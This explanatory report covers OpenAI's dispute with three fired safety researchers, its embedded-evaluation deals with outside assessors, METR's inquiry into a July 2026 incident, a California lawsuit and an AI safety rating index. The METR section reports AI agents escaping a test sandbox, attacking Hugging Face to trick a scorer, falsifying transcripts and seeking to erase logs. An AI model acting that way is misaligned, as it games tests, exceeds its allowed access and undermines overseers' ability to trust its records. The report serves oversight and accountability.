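### What OpenAI and the three researchers dispute

OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's account in a note of 9 October, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They gave no details, saying that the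 company generally keeps employment matters private and that they doubted a public exchange would settle anything. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company has also spoken of a "pattern of misconduct".

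The three researchers had published their side a day before OpenAI's note, in posts on X and a letter to the company's safety bodies. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says the company faulted him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had given the outside researcher a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he had OpenAI's permission and removed company secrets first. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

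OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

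Both sides agree that there was an investigation and that it looked at Signal chats with an outsider. They disagree about whether anybody passed on confidential information, why OpenAI acted, and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the letter describes an unprecedented inquiry during which the company was still writing its policies. OpenAI may well have evidence about former employees that it can't decently publish, but outsiders can't give weight to evidence they haven't seen. Balesni has allowed for a more innocent explanation than retaliation. In a post quoted by The Hans India, he said part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people after a difficult summer.

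### Four agreements

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's 16 November announcement, which offered the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. The other terms vary considerably between organisations.

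| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports, with a right to explain redactions and limits |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training runs | None reported | Embedded with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience | Findings as the work proceeds |
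| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | None reported; the first phase covers one run | OpenAI's summary lists models and records but no interviews | Findings after redaction |
| Transluce | Gaps and weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests | None reported | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance | Findings after redaction |

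METR can set its own priorities, search the records and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access. Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI admits that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but a good result there would not show that OpenAI's other runs were free of bad behaviour.

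Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It studies the computations inside a model, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their own training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire helps to debug a training run and later gives an opinion on the resulting model, it will be reviewing its own work. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an informed outsider might still question the independence of an assessor that OpenAI recently wanted to buy. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

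### Apollo's terms and the attestation rule

Apollo has explained its terms in the most detail. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that a team of six would look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors under control. OpenAI's announcement turns the task into four claims for Apollo to assess:

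1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. People would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Both will describe its methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess.

For this work, OpenAI will supply the relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with the available records of the model's reasoning, and a way to query intermediate checkpoints. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods. These limits matter most for the third claim. A single attempt at subversion in the logs would refute it, but to support it, Apollo needs logs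 from everywhere such an attempt might have happened. If Apollo sees three months of logs for two models, it can clear only those models for that period.

OpenAI may also withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or reveal intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will find that promise difficult to enforce, since OpenAI could withhold an embarrassing document about a new training method on the grounds that it reveals intellectual property.

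Apollo accepted less access than its own principles for embedded evaluations require. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including all useful data, logs and documentation, even where the developer would like to hide something unfavourable. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, has pointed out that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an assessor without the training data can't tell whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. Apollo called the pilot a first step towards broader rights. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential.

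Under the most unusual term, Apollo may publish information based on its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team stopped running a safety test because the model kept failing it. Apollo can look for the test in the evaluation results it has. If it finds a series of failures and no later runs, it has independent evidence for part of the engineer's account and can publish that part. If the results belong to a model outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that Apollo asked for an attestation and didn't get one, but not what the engineer said.

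The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and publishing these would mislead people. But it gives OpenAI control over the remarks that Apollo can't confirm any other way, which may be the most valuable ones. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the statement might be false, true and damaging, or impossible to confirm without revealing a trade secret. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many requests it made and how many OpenAI refused, since 2 refusals out of 40 would suggest something quite different from 30 out of 40.

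Asking for an attestation may also expose the person who talked. If OpenAI has authorised eight people to speak to Apollo and only two of them worked on the test, managers can make a good guess at who it was. Employees outside the authorised group have even less protection. If one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI responded to criticism of these rules by saying that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they have learned informally.

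### Publication terms since 2025

Apollo may tell the public more than earlier assessors of OpenAI could. Older contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything from their work. One also classed its terms as confidential, so an assessor under that contract wasn't free to tell readers about its restrictions. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay all its assessors, some of whom declined, and never made payment depend on the results.

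METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked under somewhat different terms in a pilot review in July and August 2026. Reuters reported on 22 October that OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report, while the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. The Wall Street Journal reported that METR did say, presumably with OpenAI's consent, that the company had redacted some of the findings. Both organisations expected more transparency in future evaluations.

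Apollo got broader disclosure rights in November. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from assessing those conclusions, much as METR could at Anthropic, but OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a finding. The disclosure terms improved within a year, even if the access fell short of what Altman had promised.

### Who could see what

The people who have commented on these events saw different parts of them. Korbak and Balesni know what happened inside OpenAI until 1 October, but both left before it signed the November agreements. Korbak dealt with METR directly and says he raised concerns that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. When he wrote on X that Altman's pledge was an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back, he could draw on his experience of how OpenAI had treated METR,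 but he knew the new terms only from public statements.

The assessors know the agreements firsthand and will see how OpenAI applies them. So far they have mainly described the terms, because the work was just beginning when they wrote. They need OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of the project and perhaps the next one, so they have a reason to phrase complaints gently. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on several studies before the pilot.

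Journalists can reach people who won't speak publicly. The Wall Street Journal cites "people familiar with the matter" for its statement that the scope of METR's earlier inquiry caused friction inside OpenAI. The newspaper knows who these people are and can judge their position, but readers can't tell whether they are different from the people the article names. If Korbak was one of them, his named and unnamed remarks would be a single source. OpenAI confirmed part of the background, saying that its vice president of research and safety had wanted to make sure outside groups could not view its intellectual property.

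Mowshowitz and Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group called Nightingale, are among the outside researchers and commentators who read the published terms. The Mother Jones article is also based largely on the terms. None of these writers claims to know how an interview at OpenAI goes. Their advantage is that anyone can repeat their work by opening the same announcements and looking for the same clauses.

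OpenAI has more direct knowledge of its programme than any other observer, but in November it had strong reasons to present the programme favourably. California had just sued the company, alleging a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and OpenAI was also under pressure over the July attack.

### Five tests for an observer's account

A reader can ask five questions about accounts like these. Did the person witness the event or hear about it from someone else? Does the person gain if others believe the account? Has anyone with a separate source confirmed it? Does it include details that could be proved wrong, such as a date, a document or a number? Is the person willing to be named?

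These tests often conflict, because people with direct knowledge of a dispute nearly always have an interest in it. A reader who dismissed everyone with an interest would have few firsthand sources left. It is more useful to ask what a source's interest would lead them to say. Apollo has little reason to exaggerate the limits on its access, because listing them publicly risks annoying its host and weakening the authority of its own future reports. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the magazine discloses. That interest would matter a great deal if readers had to take the magazine's word about a private conversation, but it matters much less for a footnote they can look up.

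Corroboration is the easiest of the five to get wrong, because news outlets repeat each other. The Wall Street Journal published the account of the Signal chats first, and The Free Press Journal and The Hans India then relied on its report. The three articles therefore amount to one investigation, and details changed in the retelling. The Hans India states that the original report did not reveal whom the researchers had been messaging, although the original names him.

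Named sources are accountable for what they say, but they are disproportionately people who have left the company, because they risk less by speaking openly than current staff do. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, and current staff, who know more, are likelier to ask for anonymity.

### The claim that access is narrower than Altman pledged

Many AI safety researchers made this claim within a day of the announcement. It is specific, its supporters gave their names, and readers can test it by comparing the pledge of "employee-like access" with the terms.

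Von Arx told NPR, in the article that Boise State Public Radio carried, that the assessors differed from employees in two ways. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and none had access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. It would be unusual for an employee to be allowed to discuss company matters only with approved colleagues and to be unable to read the company's messages. OpenAI's printed reply addresses interviews but not Slack.

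The assessors' own statements and OpenAI's footnote about METR's scope support her reading. In October METR had also said that for such work it would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. That standard is more precise than Altman's phrase, and fairer, since OpenAI presumably doesn't show everything to every employee. According to its footnote, OpenAI offered METR less than METR's proposal called for.

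OpenAI's answer is reasonable, although it doesn't rebut the claim. The company says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that this is a first phase and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are assessing. That may be enough for some questions. Apollo, for example, probably needs the training data and rewards more than access to Slack to find out whether training rewarded subversion. Reuters has reported that AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Even Anthropic, which promised METR office space and internal tools, tells its staff not to share model architectures.

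So the claim holds for access, but the terms don't establish that OpenAI is deliberately retreating from the pledge, because they can't show what the company intends to do next. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets that commitment. He takes the company's silence about Altman's pledge as a sign of retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

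It is also still unclear how much the limits will damage the assessments. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo's reports should settle this, since Apollo can name the questions it was unable to assess.

### The claim that staff are afraid to speak to assessors

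No published document can confirm or refute the claim that employees are afraid to talk to outsiders. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that he and the other two were hearing from colleagues who were "afraid to talk to third parties now". The letter to OpenAI's safety bodies makes the same point and adds that employees no longer know what the company permits. Wang's concern is a prediction that staff will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is really happening.

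The three know first-hand about their own dismissals but only second-hand how their former colleagues feel, and they have an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. All three signed the claim, but they wrote the letter together and may have heard from the same colleagues, so their joint account is little stronger as evidence than one person's would be. They don't say how many people are afraid, which teams they work in, or whether anyone has refused to talk to an assessor. No current employee has confirmed the claim by name.

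OpenAI's reply doesn't refute it either. The company says it encourages criticism, has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and has many researchers who already work productively with outside safety organisations. All of that could be true while other employees are frightened, because their fear depends on what they believe about the dismissals, and OpenAI has told them little publicly. Even if the company had good grounds in all three cases, an employee who doesn't know what conduct led to the dismissals may decide it is safest to avoid assessors altogether. The claim is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals, but the evidence for it is thin.

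The lack of confirmation from current employees hardly counts against such a claim, because people who are afraid to speak are also unlikely to say they are afraid. Outsiders would expect to hear nothing whether employees were contented or frightened.

The same difficulty affects everything else the assessors might hope to learn from staff. Suppose ten employees know of a serious problem, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an assessor, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3%. An assessor who began by thinking the problem as likely as not, and then heard nothing, could reasonably lower that estimate from 50% to about 3%. Now suppose that fear reduces each person's chance of speaking to 2%. All ten will then keep quiet about 82% of the time, and an assessor who hears nothing can lower the estimate only from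 50% to 45%. (Both calculations assume that nobody reports a problem that doesn't exist.)

The percentages are invented, but in both situations the assessor's interview notes mention no problem. To judge how much evidence that silence provides, the assessor needs to know how frightened the staff are, and staff who are frightened enough won't admit it. Interviewing more people helps less than it seems to, because a single event such as the October dismissals can frighten them all.

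It would help if Apollo published how many employees it asked to interview, how many agreed, how many approached it unprompted, and how many of those withdrew once they learned that it had to inform OpenAI. If OpenAI kept a record of staff contacts with outside safety groups, it could compare the months before and after October. A sharp fall would support the three researchers, though stricter confidentiality rules could also cause one. An assessor could also rely less on interviews and more on logs, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

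## The Hugging Face investigation: logs, payments and later events as hard records

OpenAI had shown outsiders a large set of its logs before it signed the November agreements. In July 2026, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack software, AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, found ways to communicate with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says nobody intended this and the agents were trying to solve their test tasks.

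METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

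The team worked mainly from a copy of the main message board that the agents had improvised and from about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. METR concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

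METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide.

### How the team measured what was missing

On the first visit the team received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how a typical agent behaved. The team also didn't know what share of the relevant activity the transcripts contained.

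The team could check this using the message board, because an agent must have written each message. On the second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 attack-related messages and traced roughly 30%.

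| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Signs of the intrusion | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Signs of the intrusion | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Mostly any contact with the main message board | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

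After the first visit, METR proposed a much broader set of data but was willing to proceed with the existing set if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting more data would take time. When METR's second draft stated that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the activity, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. METR's freedom to describe the gap seems to have given OpenAI a reason to provide more evidence.

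With the larger set, the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more only to an agent, leaving one unexplained. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, so METR's claim that its set covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity is slightly stronger than this sample alone supports. The set contains a smaller share of the activity itself because some transcripts end early or have gaps.

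The extra data changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had made their own transcripts show false results. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case it saw was a small and obvious test.

### Which conclusions survive missing logs

Some of METR's conclusions would stand even if OpenAI had withheld a lot of evidence. For example, agents divided up work and noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task. One genuine transcript can establish that this happened, whatever the other transcripts contain. Forgery is still possible, but OpenAI would have had to make the forged transcripts match the messages on the board, and they would have made its own models look bad.

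Hugging Face also kept its own records, which OpenAI did not control. It reported that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and METR's analysis of the transcripts supports that date. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

The counts are less reliable. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by looking for contact with the main board, and METR's completeness test started from messages on the same board. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the board, its transcript could be missing and the test would not detect the gap. The team found agents communicating elsewhere, although METR believes this was a small minority of the traffic.

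Claims that something never happened depend most on complete data. METR found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking, but none that did. Suppose three agents had alerted a human, and each independently had a 90% chance of being in the data. The chance that all three were missing would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Randomly missing 10% of the data therefore weakens this conclusion only slightly, provided the team would have recognised such a case in the data it had.

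Gaps caused by the behaviour under investigation are more serious. Some agents wanted to erase parts of their transcripts. METR saw no successful attempt up to 13 July, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control over OpenAI's systems that they could have edited it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board materially, but can't rule it out.

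OpenAI told METR that it had not removed anything from the transcripts, and the team noticed no sign of removals.

### An AI analyst supplied by OpenAI

Three people can't read a thousand transcripts of that length in six days, so the team delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR warns that these agents were often unreliable and that it had to defer to them substantially. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A scan for falsified transcripts missed a case involving the agent that had founded the message board.

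GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. An internal research model ran the rest, and METR could not query that model because OpenAI had shut it down. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made its summaries too charitable. METR also could not rule out that Sol had lied, and was not confident that it would have caught a lie. This resembles what accountants call a self-review threat, since Sol was assessing the conduct of other copies of itself.

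The logs are hard records, but many of the statements about them rest on a model's judgments. METR reports, for example, that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour showed an interest in the scorer. Sol assigned the labels behind that number, and the team had no time to inspect them carefully. If OpenAI agreed to share the transcripts, another team could check the labels by running the same transcripts through a different developer's model.

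OpenAI also limited what the public could check. It allowed METR to print 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. It stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own report contains almost no verbatim reasoning.

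### Questions outside the inquiry

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents and their test. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response was out of scope.

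OpenAI's own report covers some of this. By 26 May, agents in training had gained internet access they were not supposed to have, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a test of the same kind as the one in July, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack began the next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Axios reported on this history in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

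This chronology matters more than most of METR's findings for judging whether OpenAI runs its tests safely. It deserves some belief because it embarrasses the company that published it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But METR did not verify any of it. Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming it was out of scope. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI left out other alerts.

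METR had asked for more access than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In August, METR could do neither with the model that had caused most of the damage. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

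### What payment records can show

METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI for the inquiry. Readers can partly check such a statement against records. US charities file annual tax returns that anyone can read, showing their total income, spending and senior staff pay. The public copy usually omits donors' names, so to learn who supports an evaluator, a reader also needs the funding commitments that donors or the evaluator announce. These commitments are promises rather than records of payment, but comparing them with the income on the returns can reveal a large unexplained sum. The comparison may still miss an indirect tie, such as a donor who owns shares in an AI developer.

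Returns also appear late. The one covering August 2026 will not normally be due until well into 2027, long after most readers have decided how far to trust the report.

METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits during the investigation, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. This is the largest known benefit in this case, but it may never appear on METR's tax return because the US form does not count donated services as contributions.

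These credits are a weaker inducement than cash because METR used them to read OpenAI's own data and could not spend them on salaries. But they show how much the inquiry depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off safety filters that had been blocking the analysis. METR calls switching off the filters crucial.

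METR also discloses in a footnote that the team knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The disclosure is to its credit, but the pressure it describes is a self-interest threat that no payment record would show.

### What the California case could bring out

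On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the 31-page filing accuses the company of knowingly testing experimental technology without adequate safeguards and making misleading statements to the public. Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replies that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

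No court has ruled on any of this. The complaint is a hard record of what the state alleges, but it is one side's argument and does not prove that OpenAI was negligent.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. This number has a better basis than the complaint's other figures because the company reported the incidents itself, but they are not confirmed cyberattacks. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major developers by the time it called for independent investigations in the summer. The two counts use different definitions and cover different periods, so the gap doesn't measure what METR missed, but it is a reason not to treat an outsider's list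 of incidents as complete.

Unlike auditors, the state can also compel answers. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a legal demand for information about cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. If the lawsuit goes ahead, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

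Through that process, a court could test the August inquiry in ways that readers can't. METR sent OpenAI several drafts between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI returned comments and redactions. By comparing the drafts with the published version, the court could see which findings became milder and at whose request. OpenAI's internal records could show whether the company had relevant transcripts that it did not give to METR, and what its staff wrote to one another when they decided not to stop the test in June. They could also show what OpenAI knew about its agents in May and what it told outside assessors at the time.

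Much of this may never reach the public. The parties could settle, or the judge could seal documents that contain trade secrets. The state's lawyers want to prove their claims against OpenAI and have no particular reason to find out how good METR's work was. OpenAI may also resist handing over some of the outside experts' work. Its report describes the security company CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to assist its lawyers, and US companies often claim that such work is legally privileged, though courts don't always agree.

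### Judging earlier audits by later events

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI and three other developers in February and March 2026, came out two months before the attack. It found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, and METR's August investigation refers back to this finding. The agents in July behaved in much the same way. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. The report was right about this tendency, but that is much less than predicting that hundreds of agents would attack another company together.

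Faulting the assessment for missing the attack itself would be unfair. According to OpenAI, the internal model that drove the attack trained while agents were already using an improvised message board, which first appeared in mid-May. At least part of its training therefore happened after the assessment period ended, so nobody could have tested that version in March. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in July without the filters that protect the public product. If an assessor had tested the public version and found it safe, the attack would not show that the assessor was wrong.

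Chance also affects whether a public incident follows a clean report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful auditor and a careless one each give clean reports to 1,000 developers. The careful auditor has missed a serious problem at 5% of its developers, and the careless one at 30%. A missed problem has a 20% chance of leading to a public incident within a year. Developers without a missed problem have a 2% chance of an incident, from causes the audit did not cover.

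| Within a year of 1,000 clean reports | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with a hidden problem | 50 | 300 |
| Incidents caused by a hidden problem | 10 | 60 |
| Incidents from causes outside the audit | 19 | 14 |
| Developers with no incident | 971 | 926 |

A reader might see one clean report and think the auditor is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the reader then learns that the developer had an incident, the chance that the auditor is careless rises from 50% to 72% (74 out of 103). That is a good reason for suspicion, but more than a quarter of such incidents follow a careful audit.

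If the year passes without an incident, the chance that the auditor is careless falls only from 50% to 49% (926 out of 1,897), because most developers have no incident in a given year whoever audits them. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 62 incident-free years, added up across separately audited developers. With seven frontier developers, that means almost nine years, and by then both the auditors and the systems would have changed.

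Serious incidents may also have happened without becoming public. By 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission, taken over an internal service and broken into another company. An outsider could still have thought that OpenAI's spring and early summer had passed without a serious escape. California also alleges that in June OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

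The cause of an incident is more informative than the fact that one occurred. In the example, if the incident came from a problem the auditor should have found, the chance that the auditor is careless rises to 86% (60 out of 70). If it came from something outside the audit, the chance falls to 42% (14 out of 33), which is lower than before the incident. To apply this to the July attack, a reader would need to know whether any earlier assessor had examined OpenAI's test environment and its alerts and judged them sound.

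## The AI Safety Index: ratings by a panel of experts

A panel of experts can give an opinion on an audit within weeks, whereas courts and later incidents can take years to show whether the audit was any good. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses such a panel to grade leading AI developers twice a year on how responsibly they build and release their systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July.

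The index rates developers, not their auditors. The same is true of the other ratings the institute lists as related work, such as SaferAI's ranking of company safety frameworks and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. But two of the index's indicators concern outside scrutiny, and a panel could grade audits in much the same way.

### How the panel grades

The panel has seven members, all volunteers. Five are AI researchers: Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose the panelists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

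The institute's staff gather the evidence. For the July edition, they used public documents available up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey they sent to the companies in April. They condensed this material into grading sheets, which show the companies side by side for each of 37 indicators. Every panellist received the same sheets.

| Domain | Indicators | An example of what they cover | Highest grade |
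| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable AI | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
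| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions given to a model | B+ (Anthropic) |

Panellists are assigned domains that match their expertise and give every company a letter grade in each one. They decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The sheets describe what each letter means. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires state-of-the-art tests with independent review, while a D means weak tests and no external review. The institute converts the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F). It averages the panellists' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

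This method gives little weight to outside scrutiny. If a panellist counts the six risk assessment indicators equally, the two on outside review and testing make up a third of one domain, or one eighteenth of the overall score. A company that went from F to A on both would raise its overall score by only 0.22 points. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a company's audits from its overall grade.

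### The grades of July 2026

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
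| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | No |

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes neither a measure of how far the panellists disagreed nor the number who graded each domain. It does mention some disagreement in its comments on governance. Some panellists found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

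Without the spread of the grades, it is hard to tell which differences matter. OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute prints a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the discussion of results. If all seven panellists graded OpenAI in all six domains, they gave it 42 grades. Raising about three of those by one step, such as from C to C+, would have given OpenAI a C+ overall. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

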